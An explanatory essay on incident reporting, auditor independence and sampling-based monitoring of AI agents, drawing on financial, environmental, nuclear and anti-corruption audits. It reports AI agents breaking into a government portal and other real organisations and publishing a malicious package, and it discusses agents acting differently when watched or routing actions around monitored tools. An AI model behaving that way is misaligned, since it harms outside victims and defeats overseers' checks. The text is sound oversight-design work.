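A rule on reporting incidents would not have stopped the break-in, and it probably would not have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach by searching old records of its agents' activity, after other OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. A deadline that starts at discovery has no effect until someone discovers an incident, and it could reward a company for not looking. The rule therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, much as Delaware expects directors to set up a system that brings lawbreaking to their attention.

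Better monitoring seems to speed up reporting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests. An alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this was how OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

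A deadline would have made the most difference between 12 August and 10 September. OpenAI took at least 29 days to send its email. Under a 15-day rule, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, and under a 48-hour rule by 14 August. The email explained that OpenAI's model could make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it while the email was delayed.

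Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Waiting has some merit, since a hasty report may be wrong, and an authority that receives hundreds of false alarms may start to ignore them. But companies can report in two stages. European data protection law, for instance, normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data and lets it supply missing details later. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

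A rule could also have specified who should receive the report. OpenAI wrote to an address where members of the public report security problems, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw the message. A government could fix this without a new law by staffing a contact point that AI companies know about. The government would also need its own procedure for passing on serious reports, because another week went by before the prime minister's office heard.

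The report's contents also matter. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. Infobae later reported that the agent did consult credentials. OpenAI and Infobae may be using the word differently, or OpenAI may have learned more after September. A standard form could include a precise question about credentials and require the company to correct its answer if new evidence changed it. Services Australia could then compare the answer with its own server logs, just as Martinez compared official growth figures with night-time light.

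SB 53 would probably have changed none of this. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the law requires a report to California, not to the owner of the system the agent entered. Lawmakers who want warning before a disaster need to require reports of unauthorised access even when it does little harm, and those reports need to go to the victim as well.

Australia is planning its own rule. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case, and it wants a new regulator that can penalise AI companies if they don't "rapidly" notify it of incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. None of this is law yet. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deadline is still unclear and that companies that report on time are expected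 to get some protection from penalties.

That protection may look too generous, but Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The deterrence condition applies to hiding a breach too, with p as the chance of detection and S as the penalty. If reporting would cost a company R in fines and lost business, and it cares only about money, it will report if:

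R < p × S

If the penalty for hiding a breach is A$10 million and the authorities would discover it 5% of the time, hiding it costs A$500,000 on average. The company will stay silent whenever reporting would cost more than that. The government can lower the cost of reporting by treating companies that report promptly with leniency, though victims should still be able to claim compensation. It can also raise the chance of discovery by getting better at detecting intruders. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach. If those systems caught half of all such breaches, the same company would have a reason to report even when doing so cost it almost A$5 million.

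## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

Server logs can help check a company's account of what its agent did in a single incident, such as a break-in. An audit can cover much more, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy, so outsiders have good reason to want someone to check the auditor.

### What a financial audit promises

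The bakery's auditors offer reasonable assurance that its accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it could influence someone who relies on the accounts, and auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit. If the bakery makes £10 million a year before tax, that threshold is £500,000, so a depot manager who steals £40,000 could escape notice without the auditors having done anything wrong. Forged documents can also mislead a careful auditor. The auditors' opinion covers only the accounts, not the safety of the bread.

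Many people expect auditors to catch every fraud, but audits are not designed to do that. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap. As early as 1896, in the *Kingston Cotton Mill* case, the English Court of Appeal excused auditors who had accepted a manager's overstated stock figures for years without checking them. One judge called an auditor a watchdog, not a bloodhound. Under today's tougher standards, auditors normally attend stock counts and must plan their work to have a reasonable chance of finding material fraud.

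### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had concealed debts and losses in partnerships that it treated as independent, though its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of them.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, saw much of this. In 1997 Andersen proposed $51 million of corrections to Enron's accounts. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway, treating the sum as immaterial although Enron's profit that year was $105 million. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to keep it. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million for the previous year, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and the partners thought the fees could reach $100 million a year.

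Andersen also missed that one partnership, Chewco, was not really independent of Enron. It said Enron had concealed an agreement that showed this. When Enron later corrected its accounts, it removed more than $500 million of previously reported profit.

Wirecard was a German payments company whose accounts EY approved for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the latest accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in the Philippines. The two banks that supposedly held the money said the documents naming them were false, and Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of directly asking a bank in Singapore about up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to keep there. The newspaper also reported that an EY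 employee had warned of possible fraud in 2016. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

Wirecard paid EY a small fraction of what Enron paid its auditor, so money is a less convincing explanation for EY's failure. EY's more basic mistake was to accept evidence from Wirecard that it could have obtained from a bank. An auditor of AI agents would make the same mistake if it read only the test results and logs that the developer had selected.

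Two scandals can't show how common such failures are, or whether the auditors would have done better if someone else had chosen and paid them. An experiment in India tested this directly.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

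In practice, plants shopped for lenient auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of these plants in the reformed system and left the other 240 in the usual one:

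| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee for an audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Rechecks of the auditor's work | Very few | Unannounced visits to recheck 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors from the second year |

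Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

The rechecks showed that auditors under the usual system often underreported pollution. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

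Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reformed one, so better auditors did not cause the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. In terms of the deterrence condition, honest audits raised the chance of detection for every plant, but only the dirtiest plants faced a large penalty.

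The result on honesty is stronger than the result on pollution. Capping the top 1% of pollution readings shrinks the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues think those high readings were genuine. They also can't tell how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced most of it as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. They caution that the effects might fade over time if the people doing the rechecks started to collude with auditors.

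As in Gujarat, a second team can repeat an auditor's tests on an AI model, often more exactly than it could repeat a pollution reading, because the developer can keep an unchanged copy of the model. Judgements about how a company makes decisions are harder to recheck. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of similar plants, whereas only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, and an auditor may need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. The regulator in Gujarat was also willing to impose penalties, and accurate audits of AI developers may change little if nobody acts on them.

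### Inspecting the auditors

Congress responded to Enron, and to a larger fraud at the telephone company WorldCom, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act stops auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also moves the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years.

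The company still pays its auditor, however, and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

The Act's most original reform was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, and can fine or ban firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In each inspection, it selects some of the firm's audits and examines the evidence behind them. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for the board, so audit firms can't pressure it by threatening to take their business elsewhere.

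Research suggests that inspecting auditors helps. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them and others in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weak financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Inspections were not assigned at random in either study, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

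Inspection has not made bad audits rare. The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors also choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Auditors have also cheated on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from current and former board employees. They then reviewed some of those files to improve them before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The surprise visits in Gujarat avoided this problem, and an AI evaluator likewise needs to keep its test questions from the developer.

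### Four levels of assurance for AI

An audit of an AI company might take three weeks or several years, and the word "audited" covers both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
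| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with and without some safeguards, and a few internal documents | Testing for dangerous abilities, trying to break safeguards, interviewing key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking that the tested model is the one in use | Careless practices and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, secret training of models, sophisticated fraud |
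| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, tracking how the company uses its computing power | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, including short-notice inspections | Checks on the hardware, records that reveal tampering, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that no one has thought of |

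Level 1 was already feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected that, with enough investment, level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 possibly in late 2027. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies.

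The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. A level 1 audit of OpenAI's public products, for example, could have been accurate and still missed the unreleased model behind the Medicare break-in. Findings can also go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each audit's conclusions hold.

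The scale is useful mainly because it discourages people from reading too much into a quick audit. It describes the access and effort behind an audit, but nobody has yet measured how many faults auditors find at each level. Researchers could measure this by planting faults in a test system and counting how many the auditors report. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain work if audits became compulsory.

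### The laws and pledges of 2026

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The requirement will apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a summary and an edited version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

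The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the results. These rules would stop a crude bribe, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and that incentive was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

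Illinois also risks creating an expectation gap. The auditor has to judge whether the developer complied with the Act, which lets each developer write its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could set weak safety thresholds, follow them and pass. Members of the public who heard that the developer had passed its safety audit would probably assume that its models were safe.

TechNet, an industry group, made a related objection before the bill passed, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. It complained that without national standards, private auditors would have to make very subjective judgements. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. TechNet has a point about standards, but waiting for perfect ones would leave developers to check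 themselves. Didech may be too optimistic about capacity, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI.

California instead regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on unregistered auditors may not assess whether companies' internal controls meet state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher status as state-approved verification organisations.

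Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes some sensible rules on independence. For example, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the company within the past 12 months. But a company that wants an audit can choose its own auditor, and it has a reason to look for a lenient one because an audit can reduce its legal liability. A register helps customers identify auditors, but somebody also has to inspect the auditors' work.

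On 18 September Newsom ordered state officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, his order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside the leading AI companies.

Some companies had already promised something similar. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see decisions as they happen, which annual auditors can't. How much they achieve will depend on what they may examine, whether they can publish their findings and who can remove them.

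Then, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| Rule or pledge | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Status |
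|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | Normally the company | Law, with a register due by 2029 and some deadlines brought forward |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Voluntary agreement, signed in September 2026 |
| Evaluators inside companies | Presumably the company | Company payments or charitable donations, if current practice continues | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 |

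None of these clearly lets someone outside the company choose the auditor. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, an audit that the developer pays for can't reach level 3, however much access the auditor has.

### Taking the choice away from the company

Bank supervision offers another model. American regulators have long chosen examiners and stationed them at the largest banks, and a bank can't dismiss an examiner who finds a problem. The main regulator of national banks covers its costs through fees on all the banks it supervises. Examiners can still become too friendly with the bankers they see every day or, as at Silicon Valley Bank, fail to act on what they find.

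Brundage and colleagues list insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators as other possible sources of payment. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress by the end of 2026. The cost should be manageable for the companies that Illinois covers. Even at $1 million, a level 2 audit would cost less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

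A government that chose auditors might use them to punish companies it disliked, or go easy on a company whose AI its army needed. Choosing auditors at random would limit both this risk and the company's influence. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one for each developer for a term of about three years, and pay the auditor from a levy. A second team could repeat some of the first team's tests without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The regulator would have to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest before the draw, and because so few auditors are qualified, that might leave only two or three names.

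The bakery could never afford such an audit for its flour-buying agent. It would have to rely on the developer's audit of the underlying model and check what the developer's auditor can't see, such as which bank accounts the agent can use.

### When a test harms outsiders

Testing an AI agent can cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, whereas measuring a factory's waste water doesn't pollute the river. To find out whether a model can break into computers, evaluators usually give it imitation targets on a closed network. If someone sets up the network wrongly, the model can reach real targets.

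This happened several times in 2026. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also published a malicious package in a public software library, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters. OpenAI's agents were also in a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face.

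The models' behaviour was worrying, but in the Anthropic cases the people who set up the tests had also failed. The organisations the models entered had not agreed to take part and had no say in whether the tests were safe. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. The halt was a reasonable precaution, but it also reduced outside testing of the abilities that had caused the trouble.

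Rules on an auditor's independence would not have prevented these break-ins, because an honest evaluator can still connect a test to the internet by mistake. An evaluator's licence should therefore cover how it contains the models it tests as well as who pays it. Before testing a model that can break into computers, the evaluator should have a separate team try to reach the internet from inside the test network. It should also have an alarm, someone with the authority to stop the test, and insurance that covers harm to outsiders.

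## Working out how much to check

An honest and careful auditor still has to decide how many of an agent's actions to examine. Nobody can read everything a busy agent does, so auditors usually check a random sample. The right sample size depends on how common breaches are and how much harm each one can do.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose the bakery's agent sends thousands of messages to mills, and a share r of them are breaches, such as lies about a rival's price. If an auditor picks one message at random, the chance that it is honest is 1 − r. The chance that n random messages are all honest is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of catching at least one breach is:

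1 − (1 − r)^n

If 10% of the messages are breaches, 20 checks give a roughly 90% chance of catching one, as *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) points out. Rarer breaches need many more checks. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs 299 checks if 1% of messages are breaches, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. Dividing 3 by the breach rate gives nearly the same answers.

The number of checks needed barely depends on how many messages the agent sends. At the same breach rate, 2,995 checks work about as well for ten million messages as for a hundred thousand, so an auditor can check a busy agent by reading a small share of its messages. But a clean sample doesn't prove that the agent is honest. If the auditor checks 299 messages and finds nothing wrong, the breach rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean hundreds of lies in 100,000 messages.

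Reviewers also miss some of the breaches they look at. If they miss half, a breach rate of 0.1% is effectively 0.05%, and the auditor needs about 5,990 checks instead of 2,995. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) finds the same trade-off in the search for nuclear warheads in orbit. When inspectors can examine only a small sample, doubling the sample helps about as much as doubling their chance of recognising a warhead.

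However, a bigger sample doesn't help reviewers find a kind of error they can't recognize. If they notice every false price but never a false delivery date, checking more will only help them find false prices.

### Sampling in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors worry about a state that tampers with only a few containers. The IAEA (1982) gave its inspectors an approximate formula for this problem in a technical manual. If D of N containers have been altered, and the inspectors accept a probability β of missing all of them, they should check about:

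N(1 − β^(1/D))

If five of 100 containers have been altered, inspectors need to check 46 to keep the chance of missing all five to no more than 5%. If only one has been altered, they need to check 95. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed, since an exact calculation for five altered containers gives 45. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also reports smaller samples from the exact calculation for a nuclear fuel plant.

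Inspectors don't know how many containers a thief has emptied, so they work out how many the thief would need to empty to do serious harm. In one of the manual's examples, a plant has 12,000 containers that each hold 20 kg of uranium, and the inspectors want to notice if 1,500 kg goes missing. A thief would have to empty 75 containers, so the inspectors check 470, or about 4%. The plant also has containers that hold 5 kg each. A thief would have to empty 300 of those, so the inspectors check only about 1% of them.

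The bakery could use the same method to check its agent's payments. Suppose it wants a 95% chance of noticing if the agent sends a total of £10,000 to the wrong people:

| Size of each payment | Wrong payments needed to lose £10,000 | Share of payments to check |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 100 | 3% |
| £1,000 | 10 | 26% |
| £5,000 | 2 | 78% |
| £10,000 | 1 | 95% |

An agent would be unlikely to escape detection by mixing payments of different sizes. The IAEA manual shows that a thief who takes the same total from several kinds of container still has less than a 5% chance of escaping.

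Sampling therefore works well when an agent can do serious harm only through many small breaches. It fails when one act can do all the harm, because the auditor has to check nearly everything and may still find the breach only after the harm is done. The bakery should therefore approve £10,000 payments before the agent makes them. If an agent could black out a city with one command, its operator needs to either approve such commands in advance or use a monitor that checks every one and can block it in time.

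### Who picks the sample

These calculations assume that the sample is random, but the owner of the records has a reason to choose flattering ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 records, ten of them bad. A random sample of 100 misses all ten about 35% of the time. If the owner can secretly draw five samples and show only the best one, the chance that it contains no bad records rises to 88%.

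They propose a way to prevent this:

1. The owner makes a digital fingerprint of every record and sends the list of fingerprints to several independent servers.
2. A few seconds later, a public network issues a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The number determines which records the owner must reveal, and anyone can check that those records match the fingerprints.

If the auditor names the audit in advance and at least one of the servers is honest, the owner can't change the records afterwards or secretly draw another sample. The method took 0.2 seconds to process 100,000 records, so it is fast enough for large logs. But it can't show that the owner listed every record. To find missing ones, an auditor needs outside evidence, such as the mills' own records.

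### What happens when audits increase

The formulas give the chance of finding a breach, but they don't show how people behave when that chance rises. Experiments with local governments in Indonesia and Brazil provide some evidence about this.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 of the villages, chosen by lottery, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what each road had cost, and compared the estimates with the villages' accounts. The certain audits cut missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network that studies poverty.

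So nearly a fifth of the money went missing even when officials knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly paperwork faults, such as missing receipts, which did not prove theft. Penalties usually require proof, so even auditing every project did not bring the p of the deterrence condition close to 100%. Even so, Olken estimated that the audits produced a net benefit of about $250 per village.

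Brazil has used public lotteries since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit. In 2009, the federal audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their yearly risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) found that the share of audited purchasing money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15.

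The warning had no measurable effect on the quality of public health care, although patients reported absent doctors and closed clinics. Zamboni and Litschig suggest two reasons. Officials who rig a purchase can go to prison, whereas health workers who neglect their duties risk at most their jobs. Auditors can also prove a rigged purchase from documents, but they can't easily prove that a clinic was closed on a particular afternoon. Detailed logs could help auditors prove what an AI agent did or failed to do, provided that the agent can't alter them.

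Raising audit risk by 20 percentage points in Brazil reduced corruption by roughly as many points as raising it by 96 points did in Indonesia. The studies measured corruption differently, so this is only weak evidence that moderate audit rates can achieve much of what constant auditing does.

An audit can also affect behaviour after the auditors leave. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared Brazilian municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. The earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8%. It also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, from 2.6% to about 3.1%, a 20% increase.

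News of an audit also deterred officials nearby. Avis and colleagues found that each additional audited neighbour reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5% if it had a local AM radio station, but they found no such effect in places without local media. A regulator of AI agents could likewise get more from each audit by making sure other owners hear the results.

Most of the reduction seems to have come from fear of prosecution or disgrace, and little from fear of losing an election. The working paper attributes 94% of the effect to legal and reputational penalties, while J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* attributes nearly 72% to legal penalties. In simulations by Avis and colleagues, raising the penalties by 5% cut corruption by about 20%. A 5-point increase in the chance that voters would detect corruption cut it by 9% among first-term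 mayors and by 1% among second-term mayors, who could not run again. Simulations are weaker evidence than experiments, but these fit what happened in Indonesia, where auditors found many problems and officials rarely faced prosecution.

### Effects on behaviour that auditors don't check

If officials know what auditors examine, they may misbehave somewhere else. In Olken's audited villages, relatives of the person running the road project became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. On average, 30% of all households surveyed got such work. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation, though officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

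In Chile, auditors discouraged officials from following good practice. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable contracts that officials awarded directly. Officials responded by holding fewer auctions, so suppliers faced less competition.

Checks can also improve conduct they don't directly cover. *Audits and Government Hiring Practices* (Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, 2020) found that audited municipalities in Brazil later employed about 12% fewer people hired without a competitive exam, although the audits did not directly cover hiring. Public services stayed about the same. Audited mayors may have become more careful in general.

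AI agents could cause the same problem as in Chile. Suppose the bakery checks every payment its agent makes through an approved payment tool, but rarely checks what the agent does in a web browser. The agent, or an employee who finds the checks annoying, may start paying suppliers through the browser. The bakery should base how often it checks payments on their size, whichever tool the agent uses. It should also watch for a shift from one tool to another after the checks begin.

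### Insiders and undetected fraud

Companies can hide a lot from their auditors. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that only about a third of frauds at large American listed companies are normally detected.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen gave the three economists a way to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists had good reason to examine them closely. If this scrutiny exposed nearly every fraud at those companies, comparing them with other companies suggests that about a third of frauds normally come to light. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the share is lower. The share would be higher if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, though the economists argue that they were much like other companies.

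Employees expose many of the frauds that are discovered. An earlier study by the same economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the US securities regulator 7%. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed its members about 1,921 cases for its 2024 report. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. External auditors uncovered 3%. The comparison is a little unfair to auditors, because many of the cases involved theft by staff too small to matter in a financial audit.

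Insiders see the work every day and know what is normal. They can also tell an auditor which file to open, while one sampling at random may need thousands of checks to find it. If AI agents replace most of a department's staff, the company loses most of the people who might have given such a tip.

Agents could do some of this reporting themselves. The bakery could instruct its accounting agent to alert a human director if the buying agent lies to a mill. But if both agents are copies of the same model, the accounting agent may see nothing wrong with the lie. An agent can also be mistaken, or a dishonest supplier might trick it into accusing a competitor. An agent's report should start an investigation but shouldn't count as proof.

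The mills could report problems too, if they know whom to contact and a person reads their complaints. However, people may stop watching if they think someone else is. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed Olken's experiment, in which some villages also encouraged residents to attend meetings about the road and comment on the spending. This reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but the effect vanished in villages with one. A company that advertises its automatic monitoring might discourage complaints in the same way.

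The few remaining human insiders become more important. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Similar protection would be useful for staff at ordinary businesses who can read their agents' logs, because they may be the only people who would recognise a problem.

### Checking a million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents log a million actions a day, of which 100 are breaches, and its staff have time to review 500 actions a day. If the staff choose these at random, they will find about one breach every 20 days.

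A second AI model could read the whole log. Imagine that this monitor flags 80 of the 100 breaches, but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless actions:

| | Actions a day | Flagged by the monitor | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 999,900 | About 5,000 | About 994,900 |

If the staff review 500 randomly chosen flagged actions a day, they will find about eight breaches, more than 150 times as many as before. But more than 98% of the alarms are false, and tired reviewers may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly. The staff should start with the flagged actions that could do the most harm, just as the bakery would start with its largest payments.

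Discovering what the monitor misses is much harder. The 20 unflagged breaches are hidden among almost 995,000 harmless actions, so the staff would need about 149,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding even one of them, which would take about 300 days at 500 checks a day.

A quicker method is to plant known breaches in a copy of the log. If the company plants 300 and the monitor flags 240, the monitor's true detection rate for breaches like these is probably between 75% and 85%. The test gives little evidence about kinds of breach that nobody thought to plant. It also tests only the monitor, not the agents, which may behave differently when they notice that someone is checking them.

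Adding another monitor helps if it makes different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20% of breaches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same breaches, the second monitor adds only false alarms. Two monitors built on the same model are more likely to share blind spots, so the company should use models from different developers and test them on the same planted breaches.

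Reviewers also need to see more than one action at a time. An agent's job may include opening a file of passwords or logging in to a bank, but the two actions together may show that the agent is using an account without permission. Reviewing whole tasks is therefore better, but the company then has to count tasks rather than actions when it decides how many to sample. If all 100 breaches happen in one task out of 20,000, reviewers would have to sample 19,000 tasks for a 95% chance of choosing that one. The Medicare break-in was a rare event of this kind.

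If nobody can undo an action, the monitor would have to stop it before it takes effect, because reading the log afterwards would be too late. If the monitor screened all million daily actions this way, it would interrupt about 5,000 harmless ones a day. The company can avoid most of these interruptions by limiting what its agents can access. If only 1,000 of the million actions could do serious harm, the same rate of false alarms would interrupt about five a day, and the staff would have time to examine each one before letting it go ahead. They could use the rest of their day to check some of the actions that the monitor had let through.

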